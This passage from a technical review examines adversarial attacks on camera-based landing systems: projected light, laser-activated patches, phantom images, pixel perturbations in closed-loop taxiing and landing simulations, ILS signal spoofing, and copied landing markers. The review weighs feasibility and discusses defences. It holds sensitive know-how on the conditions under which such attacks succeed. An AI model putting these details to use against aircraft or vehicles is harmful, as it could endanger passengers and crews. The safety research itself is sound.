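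Imitating paint takes even more light. If asphalt reflects 10 per cent of the light that reaches it and white paint reflects 50 per cent, the asphalt needs five times as much light to look equally bright, so the projector has to add four times the ambient light. That is 400,000 lux in full sun or 160 lux at an overcast sunset. A projector can't darken anything, so it can hide a white marking only by brightening the asphalt around it.

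This obstacle mostly disappears at night, because even a full moon gives well under 1 lux. But a detector at night probably relies more on the runway lights, which shine directly at the aircraft, than on dimly lit paint. LARD's images mainly show clear daylight, so we could learn little about what happens at night from a detector trained on them.

Wet surfaces usually make projection harder. At a 3-degree viewing angle, a smooth film of water reflects about 72 per cent of the light that strikes it, like a mirror, so the camera would see mostly a reflection of the sky or of lights beyond the runway. The water would also reflect much of the projected light away from the camera, and any it reflected into the camera would look more like a streak of glare than a clear pattern.

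Automatic exposure changes how much the projected light raises pixel values, but not the ratio between projected and ambient light, because the camera brightens or darkens both together. In Lovisotto and colleagues' measurements, the camera lengthened its exposure from 9 to 33 milliseconds as ambient light fell from 600 to 120 lux. The same projected light would therefore register almost four times as strongly.

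The longer exposure also adds blur to both the projected pattern and the real markings. In the earlier turbulence example, a 33-millisecond exposure would smear the image by about 6 pixels instead of 2.

### Optimised patterns on signs and objects

Lovisotto and colleagues projected optimised patterns onto a real stop sign, 60 cm across, and filmed it from up to 12 m away. The projector put about 800 lux on the sign. At 120 lux of ambient light, three of the four networks failed to recognise the sign in more than 99 per cent of frames, while the fourth failed less often at short range. At 300 lux the attack was much weaker against two of the networks, and by 600 lux it had clearly weakened against the other two.

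The attack was therefore already weakening while the projected light was still stronger than the ambient light. It worked best when the projected light was almost seven times as strong. If a runway attack needed the same ratio, 100 lux of projected light would be enough only in ambient light below about 15 lux, which is darker than an overcast sunset. This estimate is rough because a red sign and grey asphalt respond differently.

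The researchers also drove a car towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h shortly before sunset, reusing patterns they had prepared indoors. The attack succeeded in every frame against two sign classifiers and in more than 77 per cent of frames against two object detectors. Adversarial training stopped most of the attacks in the study but made the networks less accurate on unaltered signs.

Success also depends heavily on the surface, as Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan found in *Optical Adversarial Attack* (2021). They describe the image that the camera records as

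g = V · M(f) + b,

where f is the pattern sent to the projector and M is the projector's response. V describes how the surface reflects and mixes the projected colours, and b is the contribution of the background light. If V is small, as it is for a dark surface, even the brightest pattern changes the image very little.

The researchers tried 64 times to give one of four real objects a chosen wrong label, and succeeded 31 times (48 per cent). They succeeded in all 16 attempts on a cardigan, 8 of 16 on a basketball, 4 of 16 on a mug and 3 of 16 on a teddy bear. Shiny surfaces and strong colours were harder to attack. In separate tests on a metal stop sign, the attack failed when the camera zoomed out too far or was so sensitive to light that many pixels saturated.

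These networks classified a picture of a single object, so the results provide little evidence of how far a detector's corners might move. They suggest that a runway is a poor surface for projection, because dry asphalt is dark, although its roughness helps the attacker, and wet asphalt is shiny. Gnanasambandam and colleagues concluded that such an attack can't be made unnoticeable, because the light has to be strong enough to overcome losses at the projector and the surface.

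### Phantom images and commercial cars

An ordinary picture can also fool a vision system. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Mobileye 630 and the one in a Tesla Model X. The Tesla braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected on the road, and the Mobileye issued a false notification in response to a projected road sign. The Tesla also stopped in the middle of the road when a stop sign appeared for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement on a digital billboard.

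Nassi and colleagues didn't need access to either system's network. Their tests are stronger evidence of danger than a detector's success rate because they show how a complete product reacted. They believe the Tesla braked as a precaution, even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors had not detected an obstacle.

A landing system is probably less vulnerable to such a brief image. At 10 frames per second, an image lasting 125 milliseconds appears in one or two frames. A single detected stop sign can trigger braking, but a false runway has to persist to steer an aircraft far off course. Its sudden appearance would also make the estimated position jump. A projection that lasted for the whole approach would be much more serious.

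As a defence, the researchers trained four small networks to use an object's light, context, surface and apparent depth to judge whether it was real. Together the networks detected 99.4 per cent of phantoms with no false alarms. The depth check would help less on a runway, where real markings are as flat as projected ones.

### A laser that activates a patch

Daylight interferes less with a laser aimed at the camera, because the laser's light enters the lens directly instead of reflecting off the ground. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined a laser with a printed patch. Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which records an image row by row, so a flickering light can add a coloured band across part of the picture. The researchers optimised the patch and the band together so that the patch had almost no effect on the detector until the band covered it.

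They report an average success rate of 91.9 per cent at 50 m, the distance from the laser to the car. The patch, 60 cm square, was between 15 m and 1 m from the car, which was moving at 5 km/h. The researchers had white-box access and counted only the best 50 consecutive frames out of about 300 in each video. The average covers attacks that hid an object (100 per cent) and attacks that created one (83.3 per cent), but not attacks that changed one object into another, which succeeded in 68.7 per cent of frames.

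How often the attack makes a detector report an object that isn't there depends strongly on how many frames are counted. The rate averages about 44 per cent across the three detectors over the best 150 consecutive frames. The patches also transferred unevenly between detectors, and those that created an object for either of two YOLO detectors never did so for Faster R-CNN.

The attack succeeded less often at higher speeds because the laser became harder to aim. As speed rose from 10 to 50 km/h, the share of frames in which the attack hid an object fell from 100 to 84 per cent, and the share in which it created a false one fell from 85 to 52 per cent. Ambient light between 119 and 2,237 lux made little difference, although full sun is far brighter than that.

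The patch itself would be subject to the same size limits as any pattern on the ground. In tests with a stationary car, it had almost no effect from more than 12 m away, and at 13 m it covered about 31 by 31 pixels. In the worked example, a flat patch would have to be about 7 m wide and 140 m long to cover that many pixels from 500 m, and 44 m wide and 840 m long from 3,000 m.

The band may matter more than the patch for a landing system. From 3,000 m, the runway is only about 61 pixels high in the image, so one band could cover it and perhaps hide it. A band's edge is also roughly horizontal, like the runway's near and far edges. If a detector identified the band's edge as the far edge, both far corners would shift together, and PnP could turn that shift into a false height if the orientation was unknown. Whether a real runway detector would make this error is an open question.

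Precise control would be difficult because laser light scatters unpredictably inside a lens. In Liu and colleagues' digital tests, accounting for this scatter raised the average success rate from 41.8 to 94.4 per cent. Moving four corners in the right proportions would probably require much finer control than hiding a sign. The researchers propose, as one defence, starting to read each frame from a random row, which would make the band jump around the image. A camera that exposes every row at once would not produce the band.

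Lidar, which Airbus is testing alongside cameras, could provide a separate check, but it is also vulnerable to interference. Wei and colleagues list eight studies that used lasers to attack lidar on road vehicles.

### Road tests and a runway approach

| | Target | Distance to target | Apparent width of target | Speed | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovisotto and colleagues, driving test | Stop sign, 60 cm | 18 to 7 m | 2 to 5 degrees | 10 to 15 km/h | 3 to 4 s |
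| Liu and colleagues, moving test | Patch, 60 cm | 15 to 1 m | 2 to 33 degrees | 5 km/h | About 10 s |
| Airliner approach | Runway, 45 m wide | 6,000 to 500 m | 0.4 to 5 degrees | About 250 km/h | 79 s |

From about 500 m, a runway looks as wide as the stop sign did from 7 m, but it lies almost edge-on to the camera, whereas the sign was upright. Although the aircraft moves faster, its long approach gives the camera far more time to see the target. An attacker therefore has more opportunity, but must also keep the false guidance consistent for longer. A light that worked for only 3 seconds would fall within the 6 seconds that ICAO allows for a warning on a Category I approach.

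### Glare in a landing simulation

The best evidence on how lighting affects a runway network comes from *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers were mostly from the University of Illinois and were separate from the Lancaster team that attacked LARD images. They simulated an aircraft approaching from 2.3 km away. A network found keypoints on the runway, and PnP software used them to calculate the pose.

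The researchers varied the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 was normal, and moved a spotlight representing the sun from about −6 to 34 degrees relative to the runway. The vision system generally performed badly when the ambient light was below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also performed badly in nearly normal ambient light when the spotlight was at about 14 to 23 degrees, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to detect the keypoints.

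With the spotlight at the same angles and ambient light at only 0.4 to 0.6, the system worked reliably because the spotlight made up for the dim surroundings. A test that varied one light at a time could have missed both results. In a small follow-up under lighting conditions that the safety analysis had ruled out, 8 of 10 simulated approaches went outside the required limits.

The spotlight in this study represented the sun, not an attacker shining a chosen pattern into the lens, and the light settings have no equivalent in lux. The results still show that too much light alone can stop a runway network from finding its keypoints, so an attacker who only wanted to deny the aircraft its camera-based position estimate might not need a carefully designed pattern.

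### Lasers aimed at aircraft

Laser strikes on aircraft are already common. Pilots in the United States reported 10,994 in 2025, or about 30 a day, according to the FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026). That was 14 per cent fewer than the 12,840 reported in 2024, a figure from the FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Continue to be Dangerously High* (2025). Pilots have reported 337 injuries since the FAA began keeping records in 2010.

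These figures count pilots' reports and don't measure how often a laser affected a camera. They show that lasers commonly reach aircraft, but not that anyone could hold a timed signal on a small moving lens. Saturating the camera, even briefly, is more plausible. Software could detect saturation by counting the pixels at maximum brightness, then reject the image and rely on other instruments.

However, the crew may not be able to take over visually. The FAA warns that near an airport a laser can fill the flight deck with light and cause flash blindness. The same laser could blind a forward-looking camera mounted close to the cockpit, leaving the pilots to continue on other instruments or climb away.

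## Tests in which the attacked network steers the aircraft

In nearly all the attack tests described so far, the network's output had no effect on where the camera went next. During an automatic landing, the runway detector helps steer the aircraft, so each error changes the next image. A closed-loop test includes this feedback, so unlike a test on single images, it can show a small error growing until the aircraft leaves the runway, or a large one disappearing within seconds.

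### How an error feeds back

A simple calculation shows how an error can persist, shrink or grow. Let x be the aircraft's true distance to the right of the centreline and e the error in the camera's estimate, so the software places the aircraft at x + e. If the autopilot gradually removes the offset it sees, the true offset changes at the rate

dx/dt = −(x + e)/τ,

where τ is the autopilot's response time. With τ = 10 seconds, the autopilot removes about a tenth of the apparent offset each second.

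If e stays constant, the aircraft settles at x = −e, where the software measures zero offset. A decoy outline would have this effect because it is fixed to the ground.

Suppose an attack adds the same 5-pixel error to the centreline's slant in every image from the 2,448-pixel camera used earlier. The lateral error is 14 m at 3 km but only 3 m at 1 km, because each pixel covers a smaller distance at closer range. An aircraft that starts on the centreline at 3 km drifts nearly 8 m to one side by 2 km, then moves back to about 5 m from the centreline at decision height and 2 m at the threshold. A test on a single image from 3 km would overestimate the effect on the landing.

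An error grows over time if moving off the centreline makes the network more wrong. Suppose the error in the network's estimate of the aircraft's offset is −1.5 times the true offset. An aircraft 2 m to the right of the centreline then appears to be 1 m to the left, so the autopilot steers it further right, and the offset doubles about every 14 seconds. The network would make no error on images taken from exactly on the centreline.

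Filters complicate all three cases. The landing system in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* uses a Kalman filter to predict where each runway corner should appear next. The filter uses a new detection to correct the prediction if the two are close, and otherwise discards the detection. This would probably block a sudden jump to a parallel runway, at least at first, but not an error that grew slowly, so a test has to include both kinds of error. Filters can also delay genuine corrections, and too much delay in a steering loop makes an aircraft swing from side to side.

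### The parts of a closed-loop test

A full test repeats five steps until the aircraft lands or climbs away:

1. A simulator renders the camera's view from the aircraft's true position, including any patch, altered marking or projected light. In a digital attack, software then changes the pixels.
2. The runway detector finds the corners, and PnP calculates the pose.
3. The navigation filter combines this pose with data from other sensors, while the residual test and other monitors decide whether to accept it.
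4. The guidance software turns the filtered position into steering commands.
5. A flight model moves the aircraft, taking account of wind and of how quickly the aircraft can bank, turn and climb.

A test without monitors may count an attack as successful when a real system would have rejected the false position, and a test without wind may make the autopilot look better than it is.

Painted attacks are fairly easy to include, because the simulator can draw the paint correctly from each new viewpoint. A digital attack has to work on images the attacker has not seen, because the images depend on how the aircraft responds. If the attack needs a new calculation for each image, the test should include the time that takes.

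For each run, researchers need to record the true and estimated positions throughout the approach, the time of every alarm, any decision to climb away, and the touchdown point. A single failure rate is not enough, because climbing away after an alarm is a very different outcome from landing beside the runway.

Each attacked run needs a comparison run with the same starting position and wind but no attack. A third run, in which the autopilot receives the true position instead of the network's estimate, shows whether the network or the autopilot caused a failure.

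### How far an aircraft can move before touchdown

An attack that starts late leaves the aircraft little time to move. At 70 metres per second, the last 500 m before touchdown take about 7 seconds. If the autopilot banks the aircraft by no more than 5 degrees, its sideways acceleration is at most 9.81 × tan 5°, or 0.86 m/s². To move as far as possible and still stop drifting by touchdown, the aircraft accelerates sideways for half the time and slows down for the other half:

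0.86 × (7.1/2)² ≈ 11 m.

EASA's touchdown limits, as calculated earlier, allow an offset of about 16 m. An aircraft that began on the centreline would therefore stay within them, with about 5 m to spare for gusts and ordinary steering errors.

The 11 m figure assumes that the aircraft can change its bank instantly, that there is no wind, and that neither the pilot nor the flare affects its path. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

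| Assumption | Sideways movement |
|---|---|
| Instant changes of bank, no drift at touchdown | 11 m |
| Aircraft rolls at 5 degrees per second | 8 m |
| Aircraft is still drifting at touchdown, at 6 m/s | 22 m |
| Attack starts 500 m before the threshold, and the aircraft touches down 305 m past it | 28 m |

A study should state whether it measures distance from the threshold or from touchdown, because the extra 305 m in the last row adds over 4 seconds of flight. Most autopilots would respond more gently than this calculation assumes, and a filter would delay the response further.

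If the error starts 3 km before the threshold, the aircraft has 43 seconds before it reaches the threshold. The same formula gives a sideways movement of almost 400 m in that time, so the bank limit hardly restricts the aircraft. It can move 20 m sideways and stop drifting in under 10 seconds. Even an autopilot that corrects gently has time to settle on a false centreline 20 m to one side, and its display would then show a steady, accurate approach.

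A modest error that lasts can be more dangerous than a larger one that appears late, but the lasting error also gives the crew, the monitors and other sensors more time to detect it.

### What researchers have tested

A limited search found no published closed-loop attack on a runway detector during an approach. Bougacha and colleagues cite projects that connect runway detection to guidance and control in simulation, so the components for such a test exist. The closest published work is four closed-loop simulator studies, two of taxiing and two of landing. Only one of them searched for adversarial changes to pixels.

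| Study | Task | What the search varied | Adversarial pixels | What counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Taxiing with TaxiNet | Time of day, clouds, rain, starting position and heading | No | Not reaching and staying within 1.5 m of the centreline |
| *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* | Taxiing | Small changes to each image | Yes | More than 10 m from the centreline |
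| *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* | Last 800 m of an approach | Errors in the aircraft's measured state, and starting position | No | Breaking any of five rules on speed and path |
| Li and colleagues (University of Illinois) | Approach from 2.3 km | Lighting and starting position | No | Leaving a region that narrows towards touchdown |

### TaxiNet in ordinary conditions

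Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the runway centreline. Fremont and colleagues relaxed this rule for many of their tests because they started the aircraft up to 8 m from the line and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. TaxiNet had 10 seconds to bring the aircraft within 1.5 m and had to keep it there for the rest of the 30-second run.

The study covered over 4,000 simulated runs in random daylight conditions. The aircraft met the weaker rule in 55.2 per cent of runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. Many runs began in awkward positions, so these figures do not give failure rates for normal taxiing.

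The researchers then repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the rule every time, so errors in the network's estimates had caused all the failures.

On clear afternoons the network's performance varied sharply with the time of day. One cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which entered the camera's view shortly after noon and moved across the image during the afternoon. When the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator, the variation disappeared. A developer who tested only on pictures of empty runways would have missed this problem.

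Retraining helped a great deal. With the same number of training images but more varied conditions, the aircraft met the rule in 82 per cent of runs and left the runway in 3.9 per cent. When the researchers spread the training conditions more evenly, it met the rule in 83 per cent of runs and left the runway in 0.6 per cent. The retrained network still had trouble where another runway crossed the test runway.

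### Adversarial pixels in a taxiing loop

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* reports the only one of these tests that resembles a digital attack. A simulated Cessna Caravan taxied at 5 metres per second, and its network received one small image each second. The network performed well on unaltered images. In 400 random runs, the aircraft was never more than about 1 m from the centreline after 20 seconds.

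The researchers then allowed each pixel's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to change by up to a set limit. For each image, a verification tool with access to the network's internals calculated which changes would turn the rudder furthest in either direction. A search program chose a sequence of these left and right changes that might take the aircraft more than 10 m from the centreline.

| Largest pixel change | Result |
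|---|---|
| 0.020 | The aircraft stayed within 5 m |
| 0.027 | The search found no failure |
| 0.028 | Failure after 26 images |
| 0.035 | Failure after 21 images |
| 0.040 | Failure after 11 images |

A change of 0.028 is about 7 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

At a limit of 0.040, pushing the aircraft left in every image took it off the taxiway. At 0.035 this did not work, but the search found a sequence that turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, so that it swung past the edge. A longer sequence made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centreline, a little further each time.

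This is strong evidence for closed-loop testing. At the 0.035 limit, an attack that chose the most harmful leftward change for each image separately would have failed, and a tester might have concluded that the system was safe. Random changes were also misleading, because the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the centreline even when the researchers tried 5,000 per image and kept the most disruptive.

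With the same pushes, the aircraft reached the edge of the taxiway when it crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, but stayed on the taxiway when it crossed elsewhere.

The results don't translate directly to landing. The network was very small, and the attack changed an image of only 8 by 16 pixels, not the original camera picture. An approaching airliner moves 14 times as fast as the aircraft in the tests. But landing autopilots also correct their own errors and can overshoot, so the same kind of swinging is possible.

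### Errors in a simulated landing

In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, researchers at the University of Michigan simulated a Beechcraft Baron, a small twin-engine aircraft, landing at Ann Arbor without wind. A neural network drew a box around the runway, and conventional image matching located the runway's corners inside the box.

The researchers first gave the autopilot true values, then used a search to add increasing errors to one quantity at a time until one of their rules was broken. The autopilot tolerated errors of 6.5 m laterally, 15 per cent in distance and 16 per cent in height. At 800 m from the threshold, these percentages are about 120 m along the track and 8 m vertically. The larger tolerance along the track fits the earlier geometry, in which a range error of 120 m shifts a 3-degree path by about 6 m.

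These tolerances are probably too generous, because the search tried only five samples at each error size. The rules are also a poor measure of a safe landing. The lateral position rule allowed the aircraft to be about 106 m from the centreline at the threshold, and the 6.5 m tolerance came from a separate rule on sideways speed. An aircraft that an attack slowly moved 30 m to one side of the centreline could therefore satisfy every rule and still miss a 45 m wide runway.

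The researchers then let the vision system supply the position. Its average errors were about 4.4 m along the track, 0.3 m laterally and 0.7 m vertically. The aircraft met all the rules when it started on the correct path.

The aircraft had more difficulty when it started away from the path. With true positions, it could recover from starting points across a range 13 m wide and 17 m high. When it steered using the camera, that range shrank to 10 m by 13 m. In some failed runs, the aircraft swung so far that the runway left the camera's view. Even a detector that is accurate on images containing a runway cannot recover from that by itself.

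### Perception contracts

Li and colleagues at the University of Illinois tried to calculate in advance when a camera-guided landing would be safe. They used a perception contract, which sets limits on the vision system's estimate for each true position of the aircraft. If the estimates stay within those limits, an analysis of the aircraft's motion can show that the aircraft will stay inside the safe region.

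The researchers built the contract from about 40,000 simulated observations. They then spent 12 rounds removing the lighting conditions that made the vision system unreliable, until the analysis showed that the landing was safe. In the remaining conditions, 92.4 per cent of the observations were within the contract's limits.

All 30 random landings under those conditions were safe, but most landings under the excluded lighting conditions, described earlier, were not. Thirty successes are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. The simulated aircraft also flew at only 10 metres per second, so it had 230 seconds to correct its path over 2.3 km, whereas an airliner would have about 33 seconds.

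This kind of contract gives little assurance against an attacker. About 8 per cent of the observations fell outside its limits without an attack, and an attacker would look for those cases. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the conditions in service resemble those they sampled.

But the method could improve attack studies. A researcher could use the contract to determine how much error the aircraft can tolerate at each point in the approach, instead of choosing one threshold for the whole approach.

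### A road patch that steers a car

Road driving offers a closer parallel to a physical attack. In *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed road patches that looked like dirt and tested them on a lane-keeping system. In preliminary results, the car left its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds.

The patch was hard to design mainly because each camera frame depended on the earlier ones. Once the patch had turned the car slightly, the next frame showed the patch from a new position and angle. The researchers therefore had to design the patch for the path the car would take under attack rather than its normal path.

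Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, traced the effects of a similar attack on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. OpenPilot steers by a weighted average of the left lane line, the right lane line and a path that its network predicts, giving less weight to lines detected with low confidence. As the car approached the patch, the network's confidence in both lines fell, so OpenPilot gave more weight to the predicted path. The patch had also bent that path, and the car followed the altered path.

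A landing system that gives less weight to uncertain corners could have the same weakness if it then relies on other data from the camera. Falling back on inertial sensors would be safer because a patch can't change their readings, but a false position the filter has already accepted could still affect the result.

The researchers used the drop in confidence as a warning to switch their system to a second network that estimated its own uncertainty. The system also reused the most confident result from the past 0.35 seconds and steered more cautiously. They report that this reduced the car's sideways deviation by 55 to 90 per cent.

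The 1.3-second result is a poor guide to how quickly an aircraft would leave a runway. A car 1.8 m wide in a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m on each side, while an aircraft with 16 m to spare and a 5-degree bank limit would need at least 6 seconds to move that far sideways. The patch in one of Jiao and colleagues' tests also filled much more of the image than a similar patch would on an approach, because it was 96 m long and lay directly in front of the car.

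### False landing signals that follow the aircraft

Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019) carried out a closed-loop attack on automatic landing, but against radio guidance. In *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*, they simulated false ILS signals in X-Plane and let the simulator's autopilot land the aircraft.

| False centreline angle | Average distance from the centreline at touchdown |
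|---|---|
| 0.5 degrees | About 18 m |
| 1.0 degree | About 35 m |
| 1.5 degrees | About 52 m |

Each setting was tested with five landings on each side of the runway. Even the smallest average offset exceeds the 16 m calculated from EASA's touchdown limits.

The attack worked because the false signal changed with the aircraft's position. As the aircraft moved towards the false centreline, the deviation shown on its instruments fell to zero, as it would on a normal approach. The researchers saw no sudden changes in the readings. If the signal had always shown the same deviation, the autopilot would have kept turning and the crew would have been more likely to notice.

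The distances also show how closely the autopilot followed the false signal. All three match an angle measured from about 2 km beyond touchdown, roughly where the ILS centreline transmitter would stand at the far end of a long runway.

Vertical errors had an even larger effect. When the false descent path was 2.9 degrees instead of 3, the aircraft landed almost 800 m beyond the touchdown zone. From 10 km away, the change in slope alone would account for less than half of that distance, so the simulated autopilot's response may have added to the error.

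A false runway that looks right from every position is the camera equivalent of a signal that follows the aircraft. A painted decoy would look right without any adjustment, but it would have to be impractically large. A digital attack would have to produce false corners that stay consistent from one image to the next, and a patch would have to keep working as the view changed. The ILS result therefore shows how an autopilot responds to consistent false guidance, but not whether anyone can make a runway detector produce it.

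Sathaye and colleagues did not test a real aircraft or measure how pilots would respond. They expect the most serious consequences in very low visibility, when the crew might see the runway too late to climb away.

### What PASS adds

PASS, the simulator that Zhu and colleagues built, could supply some of the missing measurements. It simulates continuous approaches and produces images from two cameras, the matching inertial data, and the exact position of the runway in every frame. Researchers can change the light, weather or runway surface without changing the flight path. They can also add birds that hide part of the runway, misalign a camera, or put errors in the stored runway map.

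A researcher could use these tools to alter a marking and measure the resulting corner errors throughout an approach. Unlike tests on still images, this would show whether the errors last, change direction or scatter.

In PASS, however, the network doesn't yet steer the aircraft, which follows a path chosen in advance. A researcher could feed the measured errors into a separate flight model, but once the simulated aircraft moved away from the original path, the images would no longer match its position. Zhu and colleagues plan to add deviations from the path, and say they will release the data when the paper is published.

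The researchers' own tests show how much error to expect without an attack. They gave two standard navigation programs the correct starting position and let them work from the cameras and inertial sensors alone. After 30 seconds, the average position error ranged from 3 m to about 40 m, depending on the program and the airport. These programs track general features in the scene instead of runway corners, so the figures don't measure a runway detector's error. But they show that a position error of 20 m at the end of a simulated approach isn't necessarily the result of an attack.

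### Can simulated images be trusted?

Zhu and colleagues also used a general-purpose image network to measure how closely their simulated images resembled real approaches in coastal, desert, mountain and urban scenes. A simulated desert image, for example, passed if it was more like the real desert images than like the real images from at least two of the other three categories. In five selected runs of the comparison, 90 to 95 per cent of the 404 simulated images passed.

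This is a weak test for runway detection. It shows that a simulated desert looks broadly like a desert, but not that a detector would place the runway's corners in the same positions in real and simulated images. The LARD 2.0 results described earlier are a reason for caution, because a detector trained on one simulator did poorly on images from other sources.

Miao, Cui and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results with a 150-gram indoor aircraft in *FalconWing*. They built a simulation of their flying arena from about 2,000 photographs taken with the aircraft's camera, and trained a network entirely in that simulation. The network then landed the real aircraft on a pad 2 m wide in 8 of 10 attempts.

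The result shows that a network trained to land in simulation can also land a real aircraft. But the simulation copied one room, the aircraft started only about 20 m away, and the researchers tested no attacks. With 10 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.

How far to trust a simulator also depends on the attack. A missing threshold or a parallel decoy involves large shapes that most simulators can draw accurately. An optimised patch may depend on small details of colour, blur and camera noise, so its simulated results are much less likely to hold for a real camera.

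The most direct check would be to run the same detector on real footage and on a simulated copy of the same approach, then compare the corner errors frame by frame. Zhu and colleagues couldn't do this because most of their real images lacked the aircraft's position or the camera's settings. Developers who record their own flights have that information, so they could make the comparison before relying on simulated attacks.

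## Attacks on drones that land on pads and markers

Small drones often land by flying over a marked pad and descending onto it. According to *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (2026), early camera-based systems relied on markers on the landing surface, while many later ones use neural networks to find a safe landing area. Researchers have attacked both kinds, mostly in simulation, but none of these attacks involved a runway.

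### A view from above

A drone's camera views the pad from directly above, a few metres away, whereas an airliner's camera views the runway almost edge-on from kilometres away. Suppose a drone hovers 10 m above a square marker 1 m wide. Its camera has a 60-degree horizontal field of view and produces an image 1,280 pixels wide, which gives a focal length of about 1,109 pixels. The table compares this case with the earlier runway example, which used a 2,448-pixel image. All figures are calculated.

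| | Drone 10 m above a marker | Airliner 3,000 m from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Size of target in the image | 111 × 111 pixels | 32 pixels wide, 61 pixels high |
| Sideways error from one pixel | 0.9 cm | 2.8 m |
| Distance error from one pixel of width | 9 cm in height | 94 m along the track |
| Room to either side | 0.5 m | About 16 m |
| Pixels of error that use up that room | About 55 | Fewer than 6 |

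The drone's 0.5 m assumes a pad 1.5 m wide and landing legs 0.5 m apart. A larger pad allows a larger error.

An attacker can get much more detail into a drone's image of a pad than into an aircraft's image of a runway, because a 10 cm shape on the pad covers about 11 pixels from a height of 10 m. But to make the drone miss, the attacker would have to shift the marker's apparent centre by half the marker's width. As on a runway approach, a fixed error in pixels matters less at closer range, so an error of 55 pixels equals 50 cm at a height of 10 m and 5 cm at 1 m.

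A drone can also hover to check a marker before it lands. *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (Schroder, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that hovers when it detects a possible marker and collects results from several frames. If enough of them agree, it descends. Otherwise it resumes the search, and if it still finds nothing, it follows a failsafe procedure such as returning home. An airliner can climb away and try again, but it can't hover above the runway to collect more images.

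The final moments of landing are harder because the camera gets too close to see the whole marker. If the drone's image is 720 pixels high, a 1 m marker fills it from top to bottom at a height of about 1.5 m. *Precision Landing of a UAV on a Moving Platform for Outdoor Applications* (2022) solves this with three groups of markers of decreasing size, so that at least one group stays in view until touchdown.

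### How software reads a coded marker

The most common landing markers, such as AprilTags and ArUco markers, are squares with a plain border around a grid of black and white cells that encodes an identity number. *Unveiling the Potential of iMarkers* (2025) describes how the AprilTag software detects sharp changes in brightness, joins them into straight lines and picks out four-sided shapes that could be a marker's border. The software then reads the cells and corrects errors. The four corners give the pose, much as a runway's corners do.

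Such software does not need a neural network, so a pattern optimised using a network's gradients has no network to attack unless the drone also uses one to find the marker.

The code protects well against accidental misreadings. Li (2025) points out in *Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks* that a 6-by-6 grid of cells allows 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, combinations. Designers use only a small share of them, chosen to differ from one another in many cells. If every pair of codes differs in at least 11 cells, a marker with 5 misread cells still matches its own code better than any other.

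Error correction doesn't protect against a copied marker. Anyone can see the code and copy it without errors, so the software can't tell the copy from the original. A copy of the wrong size would give a false height, like the half-sized runway outline described earlier, and an altimeter would reveal it. An altimeter wouldn't reveal a copy of the right size, because the estimated height would be correct.

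Li proposes showing the marker on an electronic display so that its code can change. His example is an autonomous bus that carries a marker on its roof so that roadside cameras can locate it. If the cameras detect two identical markers, the bus switches to a new code and sends them the new code. To defeat an attacker who quickly copies it, the bus and cameras can synchronize the exact moment of the change. A landing pad could do the same with an approaching drone, although it would need power and a secure radio link. Li did not test the idea, and it would not help if someone covered the pad.

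### The missing test of a tampered pad

A limited search found no published experiment that measured where a drone landed after researchers put an adversarial patch on a landing pad, copied its marker or covered part of it. Skysong Innovations' *Enhancing Urban UAV Operations with Multi-Dimensional Fiducial Markers* (2025), a page offering a technology for licensing, lists tampering among the weaknesses of drone landing markers but gives no test results.

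Schroder and colleagues come closest to studying such attacks, although that wasn't their aim. They placed false markers near the correct one in simulated scenes and compared three versions of a landing system. One found the marker with classical software, and the other two used a neural network.

| Version | Marker missed | Successful landing | Collision | Poor landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, classical software | 4.00% | 24.67% | 71.33% | 4.00% |
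| 2, neural network | 2.67% | 42.00% | 48.67% | 9.34% |
| 3, neural network and better route planning | 2.00% | 84.00% | 3.33% | 12.67% |

The researchers have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the network clearly outperformed the classical software at finding markers. If each of the 150 scenarios is counted once, the three versions missed 6, 4 and 3 markers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement in landings came from avoiding obstacles.

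The share of all flights that ended in a poor landing rose from version to version, at least partly because later versions crashed less often on the way and so attempted more landings. Among flights without a collision, the share was about 14, 18 and 13 per cent in successive versions.

The study doesn't separately report how often the drone chose a false marker, or whether any false marker carried the correct code. A marker with the wrong code only tests whether the software can read the code, so an exact copy is needed to test whether the software can be deceived.

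In early tests, the classical software had trouble when shadows hid part of a marker, the sun caused glare or the drone was high up. An attacker who obscured a marker would probably get the same result, with the drone continuing to search and then returning home. This is an availability failure, as when a runway detector finds no runway.

### Pads found by neural networks

A neural network can find a pad that has no code, but the software then has less to check. In *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Bansal, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated air taxi uses a network to draw a bounding box around a helipad, and the centre of the box becomes the landing target.

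Box errors matter more for a drone that aims for the center of the detected box than for a runway system that calculates its position from corners. Suppose a helipad is 10 m wide and the box extends 2 m too far on one side, perhaps because the network has included a shape painted next to the pad. The landing target then moves by 1 m. The box's overlap with the true box is still 0.83, so a study that required an overlap of 0.5 or 0.75 would count the detection as correct. If the box includes the shape throughout the descent, the error stays at 1 m.

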